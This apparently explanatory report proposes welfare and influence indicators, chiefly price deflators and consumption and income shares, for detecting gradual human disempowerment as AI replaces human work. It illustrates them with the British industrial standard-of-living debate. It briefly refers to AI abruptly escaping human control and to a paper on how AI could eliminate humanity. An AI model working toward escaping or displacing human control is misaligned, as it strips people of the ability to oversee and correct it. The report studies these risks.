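# Welfare and influence indicators for detecting gradual human disempowerment during an AI transition

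## What has to be detected, and why GDP can miss it

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human work and decisions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed the concept in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) as a contrast to the more familiar scenario in which a powerful AI system abruptly escapes human control. In their account, it can happen without any AI system intending this outcome. Firms, governments and individuals each hand over a little more work because AI does it better or more cheaply, and those who hold back lose out to those who don't. Together, these choices leave people unable to steer the institutions they live under. Detecting this requires indicators, which are regularly collected figures that would change if it were happening. Gross domestic product (GDP), the most obvious candidate, could keep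 rising throughout.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that economies, states and cultures currently mostly produce what people want, and they give two reasons for this. People deliberately influence these systems when they vote, strike, boycott or choose one product over another. The systems also depend on people, which protects people even when they do nothing. A firm has to pay its workers, who can then spend the money as they like. Even a dictatorship cannot ignore its citizens altogether if it relies on them for taxes and as soldiers, clerks and police. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and workers have received around 60% of GDP as pay for over a century, so people do most of the buying and much of the producing.

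If AI takes over the work, both protections weaken. Wages stop being households' main source of income, strikes lose their force, and the state can fund itself by taxing AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues see a partial precedent in rentier states, whose governments depend less on their citizens because they are funded by oil revenue and similar income. This is an argument about incentives. The paper presents no measurements showing that human influence has already fallen, and the metrics it proposes are ones that someone should start collecting.

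"Disempowerment" also has a narrower meaning in research on individual AI users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines patterns in real conversations with language models, and treats the society-wide process as more permanent and structural than the disempowerment of individual users. The two may be connected, because teams of people and AI assistants could outcompete people who work alone, even if what the teams produce drifts away from what people value.

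### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Relative disempowerment means that people stay well off or grow richer but have influence over a shrinking share of what happens. Absolute disempowerment means that they can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms, even in a rich economy. Kulveit and colleagues examine both forms in the economy, culture and the state.

In the economy, the relative form looks like a boom. The labour share, the part of national income paid to people for work, drifts towards zero, while households live on income from shares, state payments or a universal basic income. More and more economic activity goes into building computing infrastructure for purposes that have little to do with people. In the absolute form, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Necessities become unaffordable, though entertainment might be cheaper and better than ever.

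The paper compares the relative form of cultural disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. In its relative scenario for the state, crime is low, services are efficient and elections are regular, but politicians turn to AI systems to learn what to legislate, how to draft it and what the law already is. Protest achieves little because the government can predict it and no longer needs the protesters' cooperation. In the absolute form, citizens also lose basic freedoms and live under rules they cannot understand.

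Absolute disempowerment that threatens basic needs would eventually appear in figures that governments already collect, such as rents, diets and death rates, but by then it would be late. Relative disempowerment may not appear in these figures at all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how people could remain numerous and prosperous, and keep their formal authority, after losing their effective influence. The paper counts this loss as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence. A low reading on some future indicator would therefore show that influence was low at that moment, but not whether the loss was permanent.

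### Welfare and influence

People can enjoy an outcome without having any influence over it, so this report treats welfare and influence separately. Welfare is how well people's lives go, including consumption, health, time and security. Influence is how much outcomes would change if people wanted something different. Coffee, which Kulveit and colleagues use to show how an economy serves its consumers, illustrates the difference. A customer who gets a good, cheap cup has gained a little welfare. Customers have influence if the farms, shippers and cafés would switch to tea once customers all preferred it.

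The two can move in any combination:

| | People keep or gain influence | People lose influence |
|---|---|---|
| **Welfare rises** | AI tools make nurses more productive. Their pay goes up, hospitals still need them, and a strike would still hurt. | AI firms do nearly all the work. A tax on them gives every household a generous income, and nobody needs the households' labour, taxes or consent. |
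| **Welfare falls** | Voters choose to slow automation, knowing that it will cost them income. It does, and they remain free to reverse the decision. | Workers lose their jobs and cannot pay the rent. Their strikes stop nothing and their votes change little. |

Bad economic news does not always indicate disempowerment, because it can also result from voters choosing to slow automation. Kulveit and colleagues expect that limiting AI's influence will often mean giving up some of the value AI could produce, so a society that protected its members' influence might well look poorer than its neighbours.

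Disempowerment is hard to detect among households that live on the AI tax, because their income, health and leisure could all improve every year. An analyst who followed only those figures would conclude that the transition was going very well. The payment may even contribute to the problem. Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a government redistributes AI profits, it repairs household incomes but moves the whole burden onto the state. Citizens then depend for their living on a government that no longer depends on their work.

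Kulveit and colleagues concede that the relative form of cultural disempowerment is not obviously bad in itself. They give two reasons to mind losing influence even if life is good. One is lost potential, since humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends of its own choosing. The other is that people without influence cannot put things right if the payments shrink or the culture turns harmful. The second reason seems stronger, because it should matter even to a reader who cares only about welfare.

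### What GDP counts

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American figures, defines GDP in a glossary entry, *Gross domestic product (GDP)*, as the value of the final goods and services produced within the country. The word "final" prevents double counting: a loaf counts, and the flour inside it does not count again. A plain-language guide from BEA (2020) gives the sum as a formula:

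$$\text{GDP} = C + I + G + NX$$

Here C is consumer spending, I is investment, G is government spending on goods and services, and NX is exports minus imports. Investment includes what businesses spend on buildings and equipment, so a data centre adds to GDP in the year a firm builds it, whether or not any household ever benefits from it.

In a hypothetical economy, GDP is 100 units, of which households consume 70. Over several years, firms raise their spending on data centres to 50 units a year. Prices, population and everything else stay the same.

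| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 70 | 70 |
| Data centres | 0 | 50 |
| Other investment | 15 | 15 |
| Government | 15 | 15 |
| Net exports | 0 | 0 |
| **GDP** | **100** | **150** |

If household consumption starts at 70% of GDP and stays constant while GDP grows by half, its share falls to about 47%. If the population also grows by 5%, consumption per person falls by nearly 5%.

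Someone received the extra 50 units as income, because every purchase pays someone. In this example, the recipients reinvested all of it in data centres. Who receives the income from growth is a large subject of its own. A famous British case is "Engels' pause", the economic historian Robert Allen's name for the decades before about 1840, when output per worker grew much faster than real wages.

The example leaves out two complications. First, much of the hardware in a real data centre comes from abroad, and imports are subtracted from GDP. If 20 of the 50 units went on foreign chips, net exports would be −20 and GDP would reach only 130. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton points out that much of the spending in the current American AI boom goes on imports, so it adds less to growth than it appears to. Second, people may consume less now in order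 to consume more later, and the data centres may yet produce something that households want. The historian E. P. Thompson (1963), in *The Making of the English Working Class*, reports the same argument about early industrial Britain, where workers between 1790 and 1840 arguably gave up consumption so that the country could build canals, mills and railways. A few years of flat consumption and soaring investment would therefore be weak evidence of disempowerment. It would matter a good deal whether households had chosen to consume less, and whether they would benefit later.

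The example does not describe the present either, since American households are consuming more in total. American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes the upward revision from 3.4% to consumer spending and to business investment in AI and software. In the first estimate, investment in information processing equipment grew at a rate of 37.4% and consumer spending at 3.8%, as *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reported. But total consumption, like GDP, can rise without most households consuming more. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) argues that stock market gains drove the rise in consumption and that most people are not seeing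 the growth.

National accountants have long known about these limits. Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of the field, warned the US Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare could scarcely be inferred from its national income, a passage quoted in an International Panel on Social Progress paper on alternatives to GDP (IPSP, 2026). The UN Statistics Division's *National accounts and its contribution to measuring well-being and sustainability*, a draft chapter for the 2025 edition of the international accounting rules, says that the people who compile GDP still routinely give the same warning. The chapter recommends using other measures from the same accounts, namely household disposable income, consumption, saving and net worth, and examining how these differ between richer and poorer households.

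Tracking household consumption is a good way to measure welfare, including in an economy dominated by data centres, but it is much less useful for detecting a loss of influence while welfare is rising. Suppose that GDP triples from 100 to 300 while household consumption rises from 70 to 105, with the gains evenly spread. Everyone consumes 50% more, but household spending falls from 70% of the economy to 35%, so businesses as a whole have less reason to care what households want. The share is only a clue, since people also influence the economy through votes and laws, but an analyst who looked only at the level of consumption would have no reason to check it.

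### The standard-of-living debate

Historians have argued for a century over a similar gap between economic growth and people's lives. The standard-of-living debate concerns whether British workers' lives improved during early industrialization, from about 1770 to 1850. Optimists say they improved early, while pessimists say they improved late or little. Both camps accept that average income rose, as the economist Clark Nardinelli explains in Econlib's *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living*, so their dispute is over how workers fared as that average rose.

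The debate has also been about capitalism, which is one reason it has lasted so long. A 1949 paper by T. S. Ashton opened its modern phase. Nardinelli notes that it intensified during the Cold War, when the optimist Max Hartwell and the pessimist Eric Hobsbawm argued in the late 1950s and early 1960s. New wage estimates by Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson revived it in 1983. The political stakes gave each side a strong incentive to find weak points in the other's figures, and together they produced an unusually thorough catalogue of ways a welfare indicator can go wrong.

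Much of the catalogue concerns prices. A wage in shillings doesn't show how much a worker could buy, so historians calculate the real wage by dividing it by a price index, a weighted average of price changes. The weights should reflect what workers bought, and historians have disagreed about that. Ashton used the prices of basic commodities, while Lindert and Williamson tried to represent actual working-class budgets.

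Historians have also disagreed about which people to count. In the 1920s the economic historian John Clapham calculated a national average for farm earnings by averaging the county figures without weighting them by population. J. L. Hammond replied that the low-wage counties had more people, and that 60% of the labouring population lived where wages were below Clapham's "average". Clapham accepted the correction. The same problem arises with occupations. Thompson cites estimates for 1833 of about 192,000 adults in all the textile mills of the United Kingdom and 213,000 hand-loom weavers in cotton alone, although the cotton mill dominates the popular picture of the period. A series that follows mill hands leaves out the weavers, and any wage series leaves out people who worked for themselves.

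The third dispute is about anthropometric indicators, which are measurements of the body such as adult height. Some historians turned to them because food, disease and hard work in childhood all affect how tall a person grows. The dispute is over what else affects height and whether the people officials happened to measure were representative of the population.

Even the choice of dates can affect the answer. Thompson points out in a footnote that the years 1780 to 1830 favour the pessimists, while 1800 to 1850 favour the optimists.

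### Whether this history is any use

The debate has lately become a proxy for arguments about AI, with one side citing the higher wages that industry eventually brought and the other citing Engels' pause. In *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, a Financial Times column of June 2026, Sarah O'Connor finds this perplexing. She points out that the data are patchy and unreliable, and she sees no reason to expect wages to behave now as they did when Britain had no universal suffrage, legal trade unions or modern welfare state. Her most important objection is that the figures leave out how profoundly work itself changed. She recalls Sissy, the schoolgirl in Dickens's *Hard Times*, who could not say whether a nation with fifty millions was prosperous without knowing "who had got the money, and whether any of it was mine".

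O'Connor draws on Thompson, who wrote that some of the bitterest conflicts of the period were over matters "not encompassed by cost-of-living series". In Thompson's examples, potters campaigned against the truck system, under which employers paid in goods instead of money. Textile workers wanted a ten-hour day, and workers in many trades wanted the right to join a union. The great strike in the north-eastern coalfield in 1831 was about job security, company shops and child labour.

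Several of these were disputes over influence, in the sense used here. Thompson reprints an 1818 address in which an anonymous "Journeyman Cotton Spinner" answers the claim that a spinner who dislikes his wages is free to leave. The spinner writes that the large employers around Manchester had agreed to hire nobody until they had learned whether his last master had discharged him. A man who had walked out over pay could find no other mill to take him, and if he applied for poor relief, the parish threatened him with prison. The address is one-sided, as Thompson says. But even an accurate wage series could not have captured the complaint that the spinner had no say in his wage. Clapham agreed that statistics of material well-being "can never measure a people's happiness".

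O'Connor's objections are good reasons not to forecast wages after 2026 from a chart that begins in 1770, but the historians' methods of measurement can be used without making any forecast. A price index with the wrong weights is misleading in any century, and so is an average that leaves out the people who are losing. The patchy data are, if anything, a reason to study these methods, because the historians had to work out in public what could be concluded from sparse and unrepresentative records. O'Connor's complaint about what the figures omit still stands, and it is a reason to measure influence separately. People today appear to care about influence too. O'Connor cites interviews that the AI company Anthropic conducted with 80,000 users of its chatbot, who worried about jobs and the economy but also about autonomy, agency and governance.

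Industrial Britain still needed human labour, and this deeper difference between the two cases limits even the borrowing of methods. Machines destroyed particular trades, but people had to tend the machines, dig the coal and lay the track. Kulveit and colleagues argue that every earlier technology either made people more productive or took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, whereas AI could replace human thinking across nearly all tasks at once. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, makes the point in economists' terms. New technology displaces workers from some tasks and reinstates them in new ones, as engineers or telephone operators, but machines that could improve themselves might end that reinstatement. He doubts this will happen soon, because so much work is physical, from cutting hair to soothing toddlers.

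The difference matters for choosing indicators because British workers' income and leverage both came from employers' need for their labor. The Manchester employers used a blacklist because they needed spinners, who could therefore at least threaten to stop work. This made wages a crude indicator of workers' influence. If most household income came from shares or state payments, that link would be gone, and even a perfect index of purchasing power would not show whether anyone still had to respond to those households' demands.

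## Choosing the price index

Household consumption and state payments, like wages, need to be adjusted for price changes using a price index, called a deflator. A bad deflator distorts the results as much as bad wage data does, and it is harder to spot because a chart of real wages shows only one line, so a reader cannot tell how much of its slope comes from pay and how much from prices.

### The formulas and the base year

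A price index is built from price relatives, the ratios of goods' current prices to their prices in some earlier period. MeasuringWorth, a reference site for historical prices and wages, explains that compilers need only these ratios. They start with single products, such as one brand of white bread, and average the ratios in several stages to get one figure for the whole budget. These averages are weighted, and the standard formulas differ in which period they take the weights from.

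Let $p_{i0}$ and $q_{i0}$ be the price and quantity of good $i$ in the base period, and $p_{it}$ and $q_{it}$ its price and quantity later. The Laspeyres index is the cost of the old basket at the new prices, divided by its cost at the old prices:

$$L = \frac{\sum_i p_{it}\,q_{i0}}{\sum_i p_{i0}\,q_{i0}}$$

The Paasche index makes the same comparison for the basket that people buy later:

$$P = \frac{\sum_i p_{it}\,q_{it}}{\sum_i p_{i0}\,q_{it}}$$

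The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two:

$$F = \sqrt{L \times P}$$

There is a second way to calculate the Laspeyres index, which is often easier. It is the average of the price relatives, with each good weighted by its share of spending in the base period, $s_{i0}$:

$$L = \sum_i s_{i0}\,\frac{p_{it}}{p_{i0}}$$

Suppose a household buys 80 loaves of bread and 20 yards of cloth at a shilling each, spending 100 shillings. Years later, a loaf costs 1.20 shillings and a yard of cloth costs 0.25. The household still buys 80 loaves but now buys 80 yards of cloth, spending 116 shillings.

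| Index | Calculation | Change in prices | Real gain, as spending rises from 100 to 116 shillings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | 101 ÷ 100 | +1% | 15% |
| Paasche | 116 ÷ 160 | −27.5% | 60% |
| Fisher | √(1.01 × 0.725) | −14% | 36% |

Both the 15% and the 60% are arithmetically correct. The household could buy its old basket for 101 shillings and have 15 left over, and its new basket would once have cost 160 shillings, 60% more than it used to spend. The figures differ because of how each index treats cloth. The Laspeyres index gives cloth a weight of only 20%, set when cloth was expensive, so it leaves out most of the benefit of being able to buy more once cloth is cheap. The Paasche index overstates that benefit because it values all 80 yards at the old price of a shilling each, and the household never wanted that many at that price.

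An analyst will therefore find a modest gain using weights from before the price of cloth collapsed, and a large gain using weights from afterwards. If the prices of bread and cloth had changed by the same percentage, the choice of base year would have made no difference.

English history contains both situations. Horrell (2023), in *Household consumption and the consumer price index, England, 1260-1869*, reconstructed the budget of a labouring family of five at eight points over six centuries. Her sources include the diets of people in institutions and the values that courts put on stolen clothes. She then built a chained Laspeyres index, which uses each budget for the years around it and multiplies the links together, so the weights stay fairly current. Until the later eighteenth century her index stays close to other historians' indices, which used different baskets, because most of what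 ordinary people bought came from the land and the prices of those goods tended to rise and fall together. Then sugar, tea, coal and printed cotton made household costs less dependent on the harvest, and the indices began to diverge.

The choice of price index mattered least in the centuries when the economy changed slowly. It began to matter during industrialization, just as people wanted to know how living standards were changing. An AI transition looks like industrialization in this respect, because AI services are rapidly getting cheaper while rent and food are not falling in price at a comparable rate.

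### How a fall of 51% became a fall of 37%

The dispute between Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson, on the optimists' side, and the economic historian Charles Feinstein shows how much can depend on what goes into a price index. British prices were very high in the last years of the Napoleonic Wars, and in Lindert and Williamson's index they fell by 51.0% between 1810–14 and 1849–51. Feinstein replied in *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998) by changing their index one part at a time and recalculating the fall after each change, which shows how much each decision contributes.

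He first changed the weights. When some prices fall much further than others, an index that gives heavy weight to the goods that fell most will show a large overall fall, even if every price in it is accurate. He then changed the foods in the index, then the drink, then the clothing. Clothing is easy to get wrong in this period because mechanized spinning and weaving made cloth far cheaper, but people still had to cut and sew coats by hand. He changed rent last, since machines had made cotton cheaper but not housing. The measured fall in prices shrank with each step, to 37.4% after the change to rent.

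If prices in 1810–14 are set at 100, Lindert and Williamson's index falls to 49.0 by mid-century and Feinstein's falls to 62.6. A mid-century wage of 20 shillings a week would therefore buy as much as about 41 shillings did in 1810–14 by the first index, and about 32 shillings by the second. The same money wage is worth 28% more in real terms under Lindert and Williamson's index than under Feinstein's (62.6 ÷ 49.0 = 1.28).

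Real wages rose by about 75% from 1810 to mid-century on Lindert and Williamson's figures and by about 32% on Feinstein's. Multiplying each gain by the matching price index gives a rough idea of what both sides believed about pay in shillings: 1.75 × 0.490 is 0.86, and 1.32 × 0.626 is 0.83. On either account, money wages had fallen by something like 15%. The entire improvement in workers' purchasing power came from prices falling further than pay, so the deflator had to carry the whole argument. It does not explain quite all of the disagreement. The two real wage estimates differ by 33% and the price indices by 28%, which leaves a few percent for differences in the earnings data or the exact years compared. (Feinstein also made adjustments for unemployment, Ireland and workers' dependants, but those concern income, not prices.)

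Feinstein found that the choice of formula made little difference. This is probably because the Laspeyres and Paasche indices diverge only when people change their purchases a good deal, and a family that spends most of its wages on food can't change them much. In the bread and cloth example, where the household bought four times as much cloth, the formula made a difference of 45 percentage points. For Feinstein's workers, the choice of prices and the weight given to each mattered far more than the formula.

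A major strength of his method is that a critic can accept three of the changes and reject the other two. But every change lowered the workers' gain, so a sceptic could fairly ask whether an equally careful optimist would have found changes that raised it.

### Clark's index and Allen's reply

Gregory Clark, an economist at the University of California, Davis, sees the period after 1800 as a triumph for ordinary workers. *The Condition of the Working-Class in England, 1209-2004* uses the wages of building workers over eight centuries and finds no trend in real wages before 1800. *The Macroeconomic Aggregates for England, 1209-2008* concludes that real wages grew faster than output per person during the Industrial Revolution, and that unskilled workers had until recently gained more than anyone else from modern growth.

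Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, compares output per worker, which grew by 46% between 1780 and 1840, with Feinstein's real wage index, which grew by 12%. In Clark's figures, wages rose faster than output, so if he is right, Engels' pause never happened. Part of the difference comes from a lower estimate of output growth, which Allen also rejects, and the rest comes from a higher estimate of real wage growth.

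Most of the argument over the real wage seems to be about prices. Clark (2018) notes that his money wages for 1820 to 1869 correlate well with Feinstein's. This suggests looking at the deflator, though differences in the wage data could also contribute, since two series can correlate well and still grow at somewhat different rates.

Clark had done much new work on the components. His data page at UC Davis lists prices for 22 English farm products, from wheat, beef and milk to hops and firewood, and a series of house rents at constant quality. Holding quality constant is important because English houses changed. If a family moves to a better house and pays more, the extra money partly buys better housing, and an index that counts it all as inflation will make the family look poorer than it is. Farm prices also need care, because households buy wheat as bread. The price of a loaf includes the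 miller's and the baker's costs, so it will usually fall by a smaller percentage than the price of wheat when harvests improve.

Robert Allen answered in *Pessimism preserved* (2007). For each part of the budget, he compared the sources of the weights and prices in Clark's and Feinstein's indices and judged which were better. He concluded that some of Clark's changes were improvements but that many others had made the index worse. He then built a third index from the best components of both. This index was much closer to Feinstein's than to Clark's, and so was the resulting growth in real wages.

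This is a better argument than a defence of Feinstein's whole index. If Clark's optimism had rested on the components that Allen accepted, the combined index would have moved well towards Clark's, but it moved only a little. The argument's weakness is that Allen decided which components were best, and his title suggests that he was not neutral. Horrell's later work also gives the optimists some support. Allen had used a fixed basket, designed to secure a "respectable" standard of living, for his long-run comparisons. Horrell found that a basket of this kind no longer matched what people bought once industrialization was under way, and that fixed weights tend to overstate price rises in inflationary times. However, that basket differs from the 2007 index, and the balance of the evidence favours slow growth in real wages before about 1840.

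When two indices disagree, an analyst today can copy the procedure by swapping their components one at a time to find the source of the disagreement, which may be a single rent series.

### The same income in three budgets

A modern example needs only two groups of goods. Over several years, the price of necessities such as food, rent and electricity rises by 25%, while services delivered by AI, such as tutoring, legal advice and entertainment, become 90% cheaper. Household income stays the same in money. The Laspeyres index is then

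$$L = 1.25\,(1-s) + 0.10\,s$$

where $s$ is the share of the budget that went on these services at the start.

| Share spent on AI-delivered services | Price index | Change in the real value of a fixed income |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1925 | −16% |
| 20% | 1.02 | −2% |
| 40% | 0.79 | +27% |

The result changes from a loss to a gain at a share of about 22%. All three households have lost 20% of their purchasing power for necessities alone, because an income that used to buy 100 units of food and shelter now buys 80.

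Further cuts in the price of AI services would barely help the first household. Even if the services became free, its loss would only fall from 16.1% to 15.8%, because the household is short of money for rent and the savings would do little to cover it. An index that averages the two groups of goods offsets price rises in one with savings on the other. This is reasonable for a household that would otherwise have paid for lawyers and tutors, but much less so for one that never paid for them.

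With price changes this large, the choice of formula also becomes important again. Suppose the first household still spends 5% of its money on AI services after the price change, and therefore buys ten times as much of them. The Paasche index now shows its fixed income gaining 26% in real value, where the Laspeyres index showed a loss of 16%. The Fisher index, the usual compromise, gives a gain of 3%. Yet if the household's tastes are such that it always divides its spending 95 to 5, economic theory supplies an exact answer, which is the geometric average of the price relatives:

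$$1.25^{0.95} \times 0.10^{0.05} \approx 1.10$$

By this measure the household has lost about 9%, so even the compromise formula has the wrong sign. Chaining helps if prices change gradually and the compiler updates the weights often, because all the formulas then move towards the 9% loss. The faster prices change, the more often the weights need updating. However, chained indices can drift away from the true value when prices repeatedly rise and fall.

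### How fast AI is getting cheaper

Actual AI prices have fallen faster than in the example. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been dropping about 13-fold a year, or 92%. A statistical office that updates its weights every January would therefore already be too slow.

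Rates of decline for individual tasks vary widely around that figure. Epoch AI found that the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold within 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reviews earlier estimates, including one from Epoch AI that costs fall 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Erol and colleagues had found that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.23-fold on another.

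Whether this spread matters depends on the formula. If AI services make up 5% of the budget, a threefold fall in their price lowers a Laspeyres index by 3.3% for the year, and a thousandfold fall lowers it by 5.0%, because the reduction can't exceed the budget share. In a geometric index, the same price falls would lower the index by about 5% and 29%. A statistical office using the geometric index would need to know the price of AI more precisely than anyone currently does.

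These are also prices of a raw material. They mostly describe what software developers pay to run a model, while a household that uses an AI tax adviser also pays for the app, the marketing and the company's profit. Putting a 13-fold fall straight into a consumer index would ignore those other costs, repeating the error of pricing a loaf by its wheat alone. Competition may lead companies to pass the savings on, but an analyst should check this in the prices that consumers pay.

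### Quality, free services and new goods

If a chatbot subscription costs the same for two years while the model behind it improves greatly, a statistician who adjusts for quality would say that its price has fallen, because the customer now gets more for the same money. This is correct in principle, and an index without such adjustments would miss much of what people gain from new technology. But it is hard to decide how much more the customer gets.

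Benchmarks give a number that a price index can use, but high scores don't guarantee useful work. A person who uses a chatbot to draft letters gains little when it becomes able to answer graduate physics questions. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, published in November 2026, describes a test of six models on tasks from the organization's own work. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard it sets for employees. The price of reaching a given benchmark score may therefore fall much faster than the price of a finished job.

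Some people may also have to buy newer AI systems just to stay where they are. If landlords, insurers and employers all use the newest systems, a tenant or job applicant with a two-year-old model might do worse each year, even though that model costs almost nothing. The relevant price for this person is the price of an up-to-date system. A quality adjustment would count the better model as a gain, even though part of the spending only helped the person keep up with everyone else.

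Free services raise a different problem. A service with no price has no spending share, so it has no weight in a normal index, even though it can benefit people. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Someone who runs one at home pays for the hardware and electricity, but the tutoring or translation it provides never appears as a purchase. Researchers can ask people how much money they would accept to give up a free service for a month, and use the answers as a shadow price. These values belong on a separate line of the accounts, because a family that values a free AI tutor at $200 a month cannot spend that $200 on food.

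New goods are hard to include in a price index because they have no earlier price. Compilers usually add a new good to the index once people are buying it and track its price from then on, which leaves out whatever people gained from its arrival. The labouring families in Horrell's work went from pottage and beer to tea, sugar and bacon, and a basket fixed before tea became common would never include tea.

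AI services can also displace existing ones. Suppose a clinic replaces £50 doctor's appointments with £5 AI consultations. The measured price of medical advice falls by 90% if the compiler treats the two as the same good, but doesn't change if the compiler treats them as different goods and links the AI consultation in at £5. The right figure is probably between the two, and depends on how accurate the system is, whether patients mind using it, and whether they can still see a doctor when they want to. If they can't, the index should not treat the change purely as a saving, because some patients would have kept paying £50 for a doctor.

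### An index for whom

A national index merges households whose budgets differ as much as the three in the example above. The usual method weights each good by its share of all consumer spending, so households that spend more count for more. Suppose nine households each spend £20,000 a year, 5% of it on AI services, and a tenth household spends £180,000, 40% of it on AI services. AI services then make up 22.5% of the ten households' combined spending. With the same price changes as before, the national index falls by 1%, although prices rise by 19% for nine of the ten households. An index that counted each household equally would rise by 15%.

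Compilers of price indices have long known that some groups spend their money very differently from the rest of the population. The Economics Observatory, a British site on which economists answer public questions, notes that the UK's retail price index left out the top 4% of households by income and some of the poorest pensioners for this reason. The Office for National Statistics now publishes separate measures for different groups of consumers. Researchers looking for disempowerment should start from these where they exist, because the first people to lose out may account for a small share of total spending.

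The historical record has the opposite bias. Clark (2004), in *Lifestyles of the Rich and Famous*, points out that real wage series for pre-industrial Europe had mostly followed labourers and craftsmen. The poorest workers appear to have gained very little between 1280 and 1800, although contemporary descriptions suggest that society changed hugely. Clark set out to price the kinds of goods modern Europeans consume, which in earlier centuries only the rich could afford in any quantity. A labourer's price index hardly changes when progress makes luxuries cheaper, which is accurate because labourers bought so few of them.

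Evidence from the United States shows why necessities deserve their own price index. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) found that wages jumped after the Covid pandemic, but by less than the prices of groceries, electricity, rent and several other frequent purchases. Poorer households generally spend a larger share of their income on these items, so the same wage rise would have been worth less to them. This is an inference from typical budgets, and confirming it would require combining prices with data on what each income group actually bought.

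The Century Foundation's *Remember the vibecession* reported that American consumer prices were 3.5% higher in June 2026 than a year earlier, up from 2.3% in April 2025, and that real hourly wages appeared to be falling. The foundation campaigns on economic policy, but the inflation rates are official figures. The foundation lists AI's demand for energy as one cause, along with the war on Iran, tariffs and climate change. The national figures cannot separate AI's contribution from the others.

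### Things that AI firms also want to buy

Energy, land and buildings need separate treatment because AI companies bid for them against households, and in the absolute form of disempowerment households are outbid. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Most of this money goes on things that households don't want, such as specialized chips, but AI companies and households do compete for electricity, grid connections, building land and construction workers. To isolate the effect of AI, a researcher could compare household electricity bills and rents in areas where data centres have clustered with those in similar areas that have none.

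Housing is usually the largest item in a household's budget and one of the hardest to measure. *Rents Have Been Rising, Not Falling, in the Postwar Period* explains that until the end of 1977, the US consumer price index tended to miss rent increases that landlords made when a tenant left or a home stood empty. Landlords often raise the rent then, so the index understated inflation for decades. Small annual errors compound, so an error of one percentage point a year grows to about 22% after twenty years.

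The choice of rent measure still matters. Ambrose, Coulson and Yoshida (2018) recalculated American inflation using an alternative measure of quality-adjusted rents, based on what landlords earned. By their estimate, the official inflation rate was too high by 1.7 to 4.2 percentage points a year during the Great Recession and too low by 0.3 to 0.9 points a year in the expansion that followed. If that pattern holds, official inflation would be too low during an AI boom, and real incomes would look higher than they were.

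Consumer price indices mostly leave out the price of land. Compilers treat buying a house as an investment and count only rent, or an estimate of what owners would pay to rent their own homes. Someone saving for a house can therefore have a rising real income and still get further from owning one every year. A simple extra figure, such as the ratio of the median house price to median annual income, is worth publishing because households that own nothing would depend more heavily on wages or state payments if AI drove up the price of land.

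### Publishing several deflators

No single index can serve all these purposes, and an analyst who picks one after seeing the results will be tempted to pick the one that suits the argument. A better procedure is to commit to several in advance:

1. Calculate the national index, separate indices for low-, middle- and high-income households, and an index of necessities alone. The necessities should include rents for new tenants, energy, food, basic transport and medical care.
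2. Calculate each with old weights and with new weights, and chain them at least once a year. Publish one version in which AI services have no quality adjustment.
3. Where two indices disagree, swap their components one at a time, as Feinstein and Allen did, and publish the size of each step.
4. State which deflators turn a gain into a loss, and the budget share or quality adjustment at which the verdict flips.

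Suppose that all ten households in the earlier example receive 15% more money while prices change as before.

| Deflator | Change in prices | Change in real income |
|---|---|---|
| National index, weighted by spending | −1% | +16% |
| Average of the ten households' own indices | +15% | 0% |
| Index for the nine lower-spending households | +19% | −4% |
| Index for the high-spending household | −21% | +46% |
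| Necessities alone | +25% | −8% |

Based on the first row, a government could truthfully announce a 16% rise in real incomes. The flip point, at about 9% of a household's budget spent on AI services, is more informative. Households that spent a smaller share than this have become poorer, and the rest have become richer. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can look up how many households are below 9%.

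The list of necessities will also need revising. Internet access was once a luxury, and an AI assistant may become a necessity if people cannot apply for a job or a benefit without one. Because revisions can easily hide bad news, figures for the old basket should be published alongside those for the new one for some years.

An index may have become misleading if the gap between its Laspeyres and Paasche versions widens, or if a low inflation rate depends on a single small component. If AI services always made up 5% of the budget and their price fell to one-thirteenth of its level each year, an index with annual links could show zero inflation while necessities such as food and rent rose by 4.9% a year, or 27% over five years.

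Public opinion can also hint at a problem with the price index. SIEPR notes that inflation, unemployment and a few other standard figures have historically predicted consumer confidence quite well, so a lasting gap between predicted and surveyed confidence needs an explanation. News or politics could explain it, but so could a difference between people's living costs and those the index measures, which economists at Harvard and the International Monetary Fund propose in work described by AIER, an American free-market think tank.

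To judge whether a price index is accurate, what people buy is better evidence than how they feel. As real income grows, households normally spend a smaller share of it on food and shelter. If that share rises for several years while measured real income also rises, or if families heat fewer rooms and buy less fresh food, the price index is the first thing to check.

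## Choosing whose income to count

Analysts who agree on every price can still disagree about whether people became better off if they average different incomes. A wage series covers people with jobs, while an income series for the whole population also covers children, pensioners and the unemployed, and usually adds rents, dividends and state payments to wages. If many people lose their jobs and the remaining workers get a raise, average wages rise but average income may fall.

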